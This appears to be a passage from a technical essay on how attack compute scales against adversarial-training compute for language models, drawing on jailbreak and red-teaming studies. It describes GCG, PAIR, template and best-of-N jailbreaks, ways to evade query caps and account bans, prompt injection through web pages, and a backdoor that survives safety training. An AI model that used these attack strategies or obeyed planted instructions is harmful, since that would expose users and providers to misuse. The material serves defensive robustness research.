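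How far repairs generalise may matter more than the number of possible attacks. In an example from Majumdar and Chavan, each round of testing finds one attack at random, and the defender repairs either that attack alone or the whole family it belongs to. With 1,000 attacks in ten equal families, their formulas give an average of about 7,500 rounds to repair everything one attack at a time, and about 29 rounds by family. A laboratory whose repairs cover whole families could hope to reach the point where further spending on both sides favours defence, while one that repairs single attacks could train for a long time as attackers do better and better.

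Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that defenders would also benefit if both sides used similar automated tools, because their discoveries would overlap more, leaving fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about. An internal attacker that closely imitates outside attackers would have the same effect.

Howe and colleagues found no reversal of the attacker's advantage at a fixed model size. However, larger models took more compute to attack at a given level of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that attack could eventually require more compute than defence if that trend continued.

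### When one opening is enough

So far the contest has had a single success rate. A deployed model has many openings, such as different languages, file types, tools and kinds of request, and an attacker may need only one of them. If there are 50 independent openings and an attack on each works 2% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

To bring the overall figure down to 2%, the defender would have to reduce the success rate at each opening to about 0.04%, cutting the odds about fiftyfold. With a defence exponent $d$ of 0.5, that would take around 2,500 times the defence compute, even if every unit protected all 50 openings at once.

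Economists call this a weakest-link contest. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to break through only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each one. In equilibrium, it sometimes surrenders without spending anything. For a laboratory, the closest equivalent to surrender would be withdrawing a feature that it can't protect at a reasonable cost.

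The 64% figure depends heavily on the openings being independent. If all 50 shared one underlying flaw, an attacker would succeed at all of them or none, and the overall chance of success would be only 2%.

It also assumes that the attacker has enough compute for a full-strength attack on every opening. An attacker with enough for only one such attack could spread that compute evenly over all 50 openings, and the effect would depend on the attack exponent $a$. With $a = 0.5$, a fiftieth of the compute gives about a seventh of the odds on each opening, so the total chance of success rises from 2% to about 13%. With $a = 1$, the total chance barely changes, and with a higher exponent it falls.

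Real attackers may not divide their budgets optimally. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017) ran experiments in which people played such contests. When the chance of winning was proportional to spending, the attacker's equilibrium strategy was to attack every target, but participants tended to attack only one. This gives defenders only limited reassurance, because an automated attack can work through a list of openings instead of picking one.

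The weakest-link model fits better when a single success does most of the damage, as when an attacker extracts a dangerous set of instructions and can then copy it freely. The Colonel Blotto game, which *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys, describes spam filtering better, because one message that gets through does little harm. In this game, two sides divide fixed budgets among several contests, and each side's score is the total value of the contests it wins.

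### How well the formula fits

The attacker's side of the formula has some support. Howe and colleagues found that the log-odds of success followed something closer to a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as the ratio form predicts. The difference form predicts a straight line against compute itself.

Tullock's original formula does worse because it uses one exponent for both sides, which implies that each side's chance of winning stays the same when both double their spending. Howe and colleagues found that attackers did better in that case. Separate exponents $a$ and $d$ allow for this, but they require measuring a second quantity.

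Even with two exponents, the formula fails when defence compute is zero, because it then predicts that every attack succeeds. Howe and colleagues attacked models with ordinary task training but no adversarial training. On film-review classification, their attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, but less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. One remedy is to replace $D$ with $D_0 + D$, where $D_0$ stands for the protection a model has before adversarial training. The first units of defence compute would then seem to achieve little, and a slope measured over that range would be too low.

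The assumption that training leaves $a$ unchanged can be tested directly. If it holds, the slope should be the same for target success rates of 2%, 10% and 50%. If training also makes attackers gain less from extra compute, the slope will be steeper for the higher targets, and a single number won't describe the balance.

Observing how much attackers spend would not be a good test of the formula. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that contests with quite different success curves can have the same equilibrium, in which each side spends a quarter of the prize's value.

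### The attack budget to prepare for

The contest provides an estimate of $A$, the budget of the outside attackers that the finished model has to withstand. Both sides spend equally in the symmetric equilibrium, but that is no reason to give half the training compute to search, because the equilibrium describes opponents with separate budgets.

The attacker's most profitable spending is $rV\,p(1-p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter, a profit-seeking attacker never spends more than $rV/4$, however strong the defence is. The same limit holds for the fitted attack curve, with $a$ in place of $r$. So if a working attack is worth \$100,000 and $a$ is 0.5, the laboratory should prepare for an attacker who spends up to \$12,500. It can convert that sum into compute at the prices attackers pay.

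Estimating $V$ is the difficult part. Attackers can share or sell an attack that works, so the relevant prize is its total value to everyone who might use it. To a seller, a thousand customers who would each gain \$100 are worth as much as one who would gain \$100,000. Attackers who aren't after profit, such as a government or a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge, may spend far more than the limit. As compute gets cheaper, attackers can also do more with the same money, so the budget needs revising during a model's life.

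A test at the wrong budget can be badly misleading. Suppose a laboratory tests its model with attacks that cost \$100 each, and 2% succeed. An attacker who spends \$12,500 has 125 times the budget. With $a = 0.5$, this makes the odds of success about 11 times higher, so about 19% of attacks on the same model would succeed.

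## Measuring what more attack compute buys

A laboratory can measure the attacker's exponent $a$ on its own model before it decides how to split a training run. It freezes a copy of the defender and fixes the test cases and the judge. Then it runs one attack at budgets that grow by a constant factor and plots the log-odds of success against the logarithm of compute. The slope of the best-fitting line is the exponent. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

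| Compute per test case | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.020 | −1.69 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.042 | −1.38 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.087 | −1.06 |
| 64 | 15% | 0.176 | −0.75 |

The log-odds rise by 0.94 while the logarithm of compute rises by 1.81, so $a$ is about 0.52. Doubling compute multiplies the odds of success by $2^{0.52}$, or about 1.43.

If the attack works in steps, the lab can fill every row of the table from one long run. It runs each test case to the largest budget and records the step at which the attack first succeeds. But an attacker that plans around its budget needs a separate run for each row.

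The lowest measured success rates are the least certain. With 500 test cases, a 2% success rate means ten successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%. For failures too rare to count directly, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes importance sampling. This method draws outputs from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which fail more often, and uses them to estimate how often the original would fail.

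The last step is to repeat the whole measurement with a different kind of attack, because the slope measured for one attack may not hold for another.

### How the slope varies

Howe and colleagues measured this on Pythia models with 8 million to 12 billion parameters and on Qwen2.5, a more modern family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They tested Pythia on six classification tasks: identifying spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. They tested Qwen2.5 on four of these tasks and on whether it refused harmful requests.

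All three attacks added text to the end of the prompt. The simplest, RandomToken, repeatedly tried new sets of ten random tokens. GCG used the model's gradients to choose its changes. BEAST didn't need gradients and built its text one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. Success rose smoothly with compute for all three.

To compare models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. Without this step, a larger model would look harder to attack just because each pass through it takes more operations. All the Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a given number of attack steps is the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size.

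The table summarises how the slope changed as models got larger. A falling slope means that extra compute helped the attacker less.

| Attack and models | Slope fell | Little change | Slope rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Pythia | Spam, reviews, helpful, harmless | Passwords, word length | |
| RandomToken on Pythia | Spam, reviews, helpful, harmless, passwords | | Word length |
| BEAST on Pythia | Harmless | | Spam |
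| BEAST on Qwen2.5 | Harmless | | Spam |

On the spam task, each extra unit of compute appears to help a GCG attacker less against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones, but to help a BEAST attacker more. A laboratory that tried only one attack would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Straight-line fits can also be misleading. With GCG on the harmlessness task, larger Qwen2.5 models looked better, but the fitted slopes rose with size.

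The slope also doesn't measure where the curve starts. Before any adversarial training, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack on the spam task than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. A laboratory therefore needs to measure both the slope and the starting level on tasks close to those its model will perform.

### Trying again

The simplest way to use more compute is to repeat an attack. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models random variations of a harmful request, for example with scrambled letters, until one worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate over 159 requests rose from 41% with 100 tries to 78% with 10,000. They fitted the results with a power law,

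$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = cN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of tries and $c$ and $b$ are constants. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after as many as 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although they came out too low for the models that were easiest to break.

This law differs slightly from the straight line in log-odds that Howe and colleagues used. When nearly every attack succeeds, the left side is close to the failure rate, and $b$ plays the same role as $a$. At a success rate of 5%, the law's slope on a log-odds plot is about $3.2b$. The two formulas can agree over a short range but make quite different predictions outside it.

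Neither formula describes a single request. With independent tries at one request, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially. The slower improvement comes from averaging over easy and hard requests. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of working on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance:

| Tries | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |
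| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 82% |

A laboratory that stopped at 1,000 tries might wrongly think that more tries would not help, because the attack would already have succeeded on the easy requests and the remaining ones would need more tries. When difficulty is spread more smoothly across requests, the average can follow a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* uses this idea to explain an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. Attacks on Llama 3 8B improved faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the number of tries allowed, so there were no very hard ones to slow the average down.

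Researchers disagree about what happens after many tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of tries when the prompt contains no added attack text. Strong attack text adds an exponential term:

$$\text{failure rate} \sim Ck^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k},$$

where $k$ is the number of tries. In their model, the exponential term appears when even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of failing each time. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attributes the exponential to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have given way, the average follows that one request. On one model, the change came at about 100 tries with 400 requests, and it came sooner with smaller sets.

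Biroli also found no constant exponent. The slope of the attack failure rate rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the failure rate has barely started to fall after two tries, but the slope showed no sign of levelling off. The exponent that matters to a laboratory is therefore the one near the budget it expects outside attackers to have.

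When tries are independent, a laboratory can predict the success rate more accurately than by extending a line. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how difficulty varies between requests and uses that to calculate the success rate. With 100 samples, its predictions of the success rate after 1,000 tries had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. Biroli's method, which assumes a different spread of difficulty, was even more accurate on the two models where both methods were compared over 10,000 tries. Neither method covers attacks such as GCG, where each step builds on the last.

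The choice of judge can matter more than any of these formulas. On the same set of outputs, one of Biroli's automated judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The two judges' odds of flagging an output differ by a factor of 15, which is as much as an attacker would gain from about 230 times the compute at an exponent of 0.5. Points on the same curve are therefore comparable only if the same judge scored them.

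### A stronger attacker or more attempts

Search compute can also pay for a more capable attacking model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming (2025)* tests more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The fitted curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}},$$

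where $\delta$ is the capability gap, meaning the attacker's score on a general knowledge test minus the target's, with both scores converted to natural log-odds. The two numbers are medians across targets, and some early Llama models don't fit the pattern.

According to this curve, an attacker that scores 60% on the test succeeds 65% of the time against a target that scores 40%. The success rate falls to 31% if their scores are equal and to 10% if the scores are reversed.

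We can combine the curve with the exponent $a$ to get a rough rule for dividing search compute. Suppose a stronger attacker makes each attempt $c$ times as expensive and raises the capability gap by $\Delta$. It multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1.73\Delta}$, while spending the same compute on more attempts with the old attacker multiplies them by $c^a$. The stronger attacker is the better buy if

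$$e^{1.73\,\Delta} > c^{\,a}.$$

To replace an attacker that scores 50% on the test, one that uses ten times as much compute per attempt would have to score at least 66% if $a = 0.5$, or 79% if $a = 1$. The rule assumes that capability and repetition multiply the odds independently, which nobody has tested on these models.

The factor $c$ applies to the whole attempt, which includes the attacker's prompt, the defender's answer and the judge's scoring. If each takes a third of the compute, an attacker that uses ten times as much compute makes the whole attempt use only four times as much. The required score then drops from 66% to 60% when $a = 0.5$. Laboratories that compare only the compute used by the attackers will tend to choose an attacker that is too weak.

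A small trial can help a tester choose between a cheaper attack model and a stronger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* considers a tester with a fixed budget who can generate attacks with Claude Haiku or the stronger Claude Sonnet, which is assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. The tester samples between 100 and 1,000 queries from each model and forecasts which model will find the most dangerous query. When the two outcomes differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right about the better model 79% of the time. In one case Haiku was the better choice, as forecast, even though Sonnet improved faster with more queries, because the budget covered so many more Haiku queries.

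An attacker's success also depends on how it uses its attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries to a defender, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could read each reply before writing the next attack than when its attempts were independent. This advantage grew with the number of queries. A good starting point can reduce the number of attempts needed even more. Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts to reach 74% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they combined their method with another known attack.

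More attempts stop helping when the attacker can't solve the harder cases at all. On ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so a general knowledge test would probably rate them about equal. A laboratory therefore can't learn much from the capability curve about the value of training an attacker, and has to measure that value separately.

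A laboratory defending its best model may have no stronger model to use as the attacker. It can start with a copy of the defender, so that both have the same capability, and then compare using more compute for further attack attempts with using it to train the attacker.

### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare attacks on one scale by plotting success rate against the average number of operations used. They tested ten models with three attacks: GCG; PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after reading each reply; and JailBroken, which puts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests. The models ranked similarly on a second set of requests.

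Making the model larger helped against GCG but hardly at all against the two cheaper attacks. For Qwen2.5, the results were:

| Attack | Success, 0.5 billion parameters | Success, 7 billion parameters | Increase in compute to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20 times |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 2.5 times |
| Templates | 99% | 94% | 2.8 times |

Most of the twentyfold increase comes from model size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. Relatively little of the increase comes from needing more steps.

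The compute totals are also doubtful. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formulas, their 8-billion-parameter judge would use about 32 trillion operations to read the roughly 2,000 tokens in each attempt. Several of the totals they report for reaching 50% success are lower than that. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on these totals and support the same conclusion about size.

Safety training also had different effects on different attacks. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. GCG succeeded against it 67% of the time, up from 36% for the original, while the success rate of templates fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. Under PAIR, the original was harder to break at low compute but easier to break at high compute, so a test at only one compute level would not have shown that the order depended on compute.

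Later training can also move the curve. In the Tulu 3 family, which has a published checkpoint for each training stage, templates succeeded 50% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 90% after final reinforcement learning. An exponent measured on an earlier checkpoint may not hold for the released model, so a laboratory should measure the model it will release.

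Averages over all harmful requests can hide large differences between subjects. Template attacks on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. This ratio comes from one model and one attack, so it may not hold elsewhere. A laboratory that worries most about cybercrime should still fit a separate curve for it, because an average that includes better-protected subjects will make the model look safer against cybercrime than it is.

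Attackers can also save compute by developing attacks on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on a small open model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a model whose weights are secret. (They give the small model's size as 0.5 billion parameters in their results but 8 billion in their description of the method.) The attacks succeeded 15% of the time after ten steps. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the early steps would have greatly overstated the benefit of more compute.

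### Operations, queries and money

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure compute in operations because the count doesn't depend on the chip or the software, and because it puts very different attacks on one scale. For similar reasons, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) use operations to compare four kinds of attack in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. But an outside attacker may run out of queries, money, skill or accounts long before running out of compute.

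For the search share, operations are a sensible unit, since both sides of the budget run on the laboratory's own chips. For outside attackers, the best unit depends on what limits them:

| Unit | What it captures | How to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Arithmetic, whatever the hardware | Divide by the chip's sustained speed to get chip time |
| Chip-hours | Arithmetic and idle time | Multiply by the rental price |
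| Queries | Exposure to the provider's limits and monitoring | Multiply by the price per query |
| Banned accounts | The effect of being caught | Multiply by the cost of a new account |
| Hours of skilled work | Knowledge and persistence | Multiply by hourly pay |

Money is the one unit into which all the others convert. If an attack takes $G$ chip-hours, $Q$ queries, $B$ replacement accounts and $H$ hours of work, at prices $p_G$, $p_Q$, $p_B$ and $p_H$, then

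$$\text{cost} = p_G G + p_Q Q + p_B B + p_H H.$$

A five-day automated search for better attack systems in *AgenticRed (2026)* took 360 GPU-hours and cost \$500 to \$1,000, or about \$1.40 to \$2.80 per GPU-hour. At those prices, an attacker with the \$12,500 budget from the earlier example could rent 4,500 to 9,000 GPU-hours. For an attacker who pays by the query, Hughes and colleagues report that 100 tries on GPT-4o cost \$9 and reached 50% success.

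Account bans can add far more to the cost of an attack than compute does. The combined attack in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation (2025)* uses about 30 minutes on an H100 chip and 727 prompts for each harmful request. At an assumed \$3 an hour, the chip time costs \$1.50. If a provider bans an account after 50 suspicious prompts and a new account costs \$10, the attacker would need about 15 accounts, which would raise the cost to around \$150. A hundredfold increase in cost would be very hard to achieve through training alone if the offense-defense slope is below 1.

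A cap on attack attempts protects a model only if it is low enough. In *ContextualJailbreak (2026)*, ten attempts reached the target score on every goal against Qwen3-8B and on 96% of goals against Llama 3.1 70B. Raising the limit to 20 added little. The paper concludes that caps help stronger models most, but a cap of ten would have protected neither of these two models.

Skill is the hardest to convert. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness (2025)* had forty human testers attack OpenAI's o1-preview at different amounts of reasoning and recorded the average number of attempts per success. Multiplying attempts by the time each one takes would give hours of work. But a skilled attacker may need far fewer attempts than a beginner, and once someone publishes a working attack, other people can use it without any skill.

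Converting compute to dollars leaves the exponent unchanged only when cost is proportional to compute. If every GPU-hour costs \$2, the curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic scale and keeps its slope. If the attacker must first pay an expert \$1,000, that money buys nothing by itself, and the next \$100 may buy a great deal. The laboratory then has to replot the curve in dollars before measuring its slope.

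Attackers can also partly substitute compute for queries. Someone who fears a ban can search for attacks on an open model and send only the most promising ones to the real target. A laboratory that limits queries should therefore also test its model against transferred attacks, giving the attacker plenty of compute but only a few queries.

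## Measuring what more defence compute buys

To measure the returns on defence, a laboratory needs versions of its model that differ only in how much adversarial training they have had. One training run can supply them if the laboratory saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every round. It then attacks each checkpoint at several budgets, with the same attack, test cases and judge throughout. With invented results and arbitrary units of compute, the outcome might be:

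| Defence compute so far | Success, attack budget 1 | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Budget 64 | Attack compute for 2% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 2 |
| 16 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 4 |

In the last column, attack compute doubles whenever defence compute quadruples, so the offense-defense slope is $\log 2 / \log 4$, or 0.5. The column for an attack budget of 64 shows how much defence compute is needed to meet a target. The success rate falls below 10% somewhere between 4 and 16 units of defence compute, and the laboratory would need more checkpoints to narrow that range.

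Howe and colleagues followed this procedure with only 500 test examples, so their data points for a target attack success rate of 2% are noisy. An attack rarely reaches exactly 2% after a whole number of iterations, so they interpolated between iterations to estimate the compute needed.

A checkpoint from partway through a long run isn't always equivalent to the final model from a short run. In one training recipe, the attack strengthened steadily from 8 to 64 iterations over the run, whatever its length. After five rounds, the attack had reached about 13 iterations on a 60-round schedule, but 64 on a five-round schedule. A laboratory can check for this by running a few short schedules to completion and comparing the resulting models with checkpoints from the long run.

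The slope for total defence compute does not show which side of the budget to increase. To find out, the laboratory has to repeat the run with only one side changed, for example by doubling the number of training passes over the same attacks.

### Returns at a fixed model size

A small amount of adversarial training initially made attacks much less successful. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each input succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. Howe and colleagues then spent 0.001% of pretraining compute on defence, ten times what the attack used per input, and the success rate fell below 10%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

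Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute overall, because each example takes more compute to attack and to train on. Large and small models improved at about the same rate, so a large model that started out more robust stayed ahead by a similar margin.

At a target success rate of 2%, the offense-defense slope was below 1 at every model size, but with the same defence compute, larger models took more compute to break.

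These measurements cover adversarially trained Pythia models of up to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. The suggestion that defence could eventually gain the advantage is an extrapolation, because no model in the study reached that point. Larger models are also more capable and so more attractive targets, which would raise the amount that attackers are willing to spend.

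### Protection against other attacks

A slope measured with the training attack probably overstates how much the defender gains from more compute. When Howe and colleagues tested with other attacks or put the attack text elsewhere in the prompt, the slopes were even lower.

How much protection carried over depended on how different the new attack was. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and this protection was still improving when training ended. Protection carries over much less well from a weak attack to a strong one. It also carried over less well when the GCG text was moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their protection after this change, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted GCG text at the start of the prompt, although Howe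 and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed.

Protection also depends on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept its protection at the 90% position on the spam task but not on the harder task of judging which conversation was more harmless.

Safety training can make a chat model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. The extra training that made Qwen3-4B-SafeRL easier to break with GCG also cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural-language prompts, whereas GCG produces token strings unlike anything in that training. Averaged across subjects, the safety-trained model was also harder to break with template attacks, but for cybercrime and illegal activities these attacks had more success per unit of compute than against the original model.

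A laboratory should therefore measure the slope with at least one attack it did not train against. The safest figure for planning is the lowest slope among the attacks that outsiders have the resources to run.

### Returns as models grow

Canale used the same Pythia data to ask how much defence compute a larger model needs. Canale preregistered the reanalysis, publishing the method and the decision rule before looking at any outcomes. It covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size on the main task, spam. To meet the target, a model had to keep the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack at or below 10% at two evaluated checkpoints in a row, without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

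All 16 runs met the target. The defence compute they needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. Doubling a model's size therefore raised the compute needed by about 52%. Pretraining compute for Pythia is proportional to $N$, so the largest model needed about a tenth as much defence compute, relative to its pretraining compute, as the smallest.

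The number of training examples needed fell with parameter count $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. The fitted curves imply that it needed about a twelfth as many examples but 33 times as much compute, which quantifies the pattern Howe and colleagues had described.

The exponent was below 1 on all four tasks:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
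|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

Canale widened the intervals to allow for running eight analyses. The upper limit for the word-length result was then 0.93, so Canale classed that result as undetermined. For spam, changing the target, the strength of the test attack or the way of counting parameters gave exponents between 0.45 and 0.61.

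Canale's main warning is that the training recipe changed with model size. Smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. This plausibly made them seem to need more compute to defend than they did, which would make the exponent too low. Restricting the analysis to the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, gives an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the change of recipe mattered.

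The exponent also depends on the kind of failure. Canale ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, this time with the same fine-tuning recipe at every size. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, but the uncertainty was too large to classify it.

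In the same pilot, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Safety training with 128 to 256 examples was enough to remove the behaviour when it included the trigger, but otherwise the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes tested. More updates would probably have achieved little there until someone found the trigger, so search compute is worth much more than update compute in this case.

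### How both results can hold

Attackers gain an advantage in one study, while defence needs relatively less compute in the other. These results seem to conflict because the studies hold different things fixed. Howe and colleagues fixed the model's size and asked how much attack compute must rise when defence compute does. Canale fixed the number of attack iterations and asked how much defence compute must rise when the model gets larger.

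A simple formula, for illustration only, can describe both. Let $k$ be the attack compute needed for a given success rate, $D$ the defence compute and $N$ the number of parameters, and suppose that

$$k = c\,D^{s} N^{g}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $s$ is the offense-defense slope at a fixed size, and $g$ describes how much harder a model becomes to attack simply by being larger. An attack with a fixed number of iterations uses compute proportional to $N$. Keeping its success rate constant therefore requires $D^{s}N^{g}$ to grow in proportion to $N$, which gives

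$$D \propto N^{(1-g)/s}.$$

If the slope were 0.5, an invented value below 1, Canale's exponent of 0.60 would imply that $g$ is 0.7. A model 100 times larger would then need about 16 times the defence compute to meet the same target, and attacking it would take 100 times the compute. If the laboratory instead used 16 times the compute to defend the original model, the attacker's compute would rise only fourfold. With the same formula and values, attack compute therefore grows faster than defence compute only when the model also grows.

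If a laboratory always spends the same fraction of pretraining compute on defence, and pretraining compute is proportional to $N$, as it is for Pythia, the formula implies that attack compute grows as $N^{s+g}$. In this example that is $N^{1.2}$, which is faster than defence compute. Since $s + g = 1 + s(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is Canale's exponent, the defender gains from scale only if $\alpha$ is below 1. A recipe that pushed the estimate of $\alpha$ down would therefore make the long-run outlook for large models seem better than it is.

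Most of this gain arises because a larger model takes more compute to run. In the example, the number of attack iterations grows only as $N^{0.2}$, so a model 100 times larger takes about 2.5 times as many. An outside attacker limited by queries rather than compute would face only that smaller increase. The laboratory also has to pay for the larger model, so the gain is a side benefit of scaling up rather than a cheap way to improve robustness.

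### Image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers working on images had already fitted scaling laws for adversarial training, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). According to Howe and colleagues, both teams concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Bartoldson co-authored, describes the 2024 work as suggesting that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient.

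More compute has still improved defences. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* cites a 2024 project by Zeyu Wang and colleagues that trained a model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. Under a strong standard attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the model classified 71% of images correctly, more than ten percentage points better than earlier work. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, so the attack caused it to fail on many images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

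In 2023, researchers trained attackers that beat a superhuman Go program with simple strategies. Go had looked like an easier case because its rules are fixed and the best programs play far better than any person. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same basic strategy.

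The Go result also matters for how a laboratory tests its checkpoints. If the laboratory reuses the attacks from training, their success rate can fall to almost zero while the model stays easy to beat with new ones. To measure the returns to defence compute properly, the laboratory has to let the attacker learn new attacks against at least some checkpoints and count the compute this takes.

### Compute spent on answering

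A laboratory can also use compute for defence after training, by having the model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (OpenAI, January 2025) tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

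The researchers also varied the attacker's effort, for example by allowing more attempts or planting more instructions. Stronger attacks succeeded more often. But for many tasks, the success rate at any given attack strength fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Human testers found a smaller and less regular benefit. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success against o1-preview at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with little difference among the top three levels.

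Longer reasoning failed to help, or even backfired, in several situations:

- **Ambiguous requests.** An automated attacker could reword a harmful request to remove any sign of bad intent. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. OpenAI's researchers blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, since much of the information had legitimate uses.
- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** A prompt that made the model "think less" left it more vulnerable, especially o1-mini. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.
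- **Unproductive reasoning.** At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on typical ones. The model seemed to get stuck in loops, which an attacker could try to cause deliberately.
- **Altered images.** Longer reasoning helped only a little. McDonald and colleagues put the attack success rate at 46% to begin with and still 39% at the most compute shown.

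Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest limit and 75% at the longest. It also became better at keeping secrets in its instructions. As in OpenAI's experiments, longer reasoning did not clearly help models resist harmful requests. The tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they show how reasoning helps against a given attack but not how much more compute an attacker would need to overcome it.

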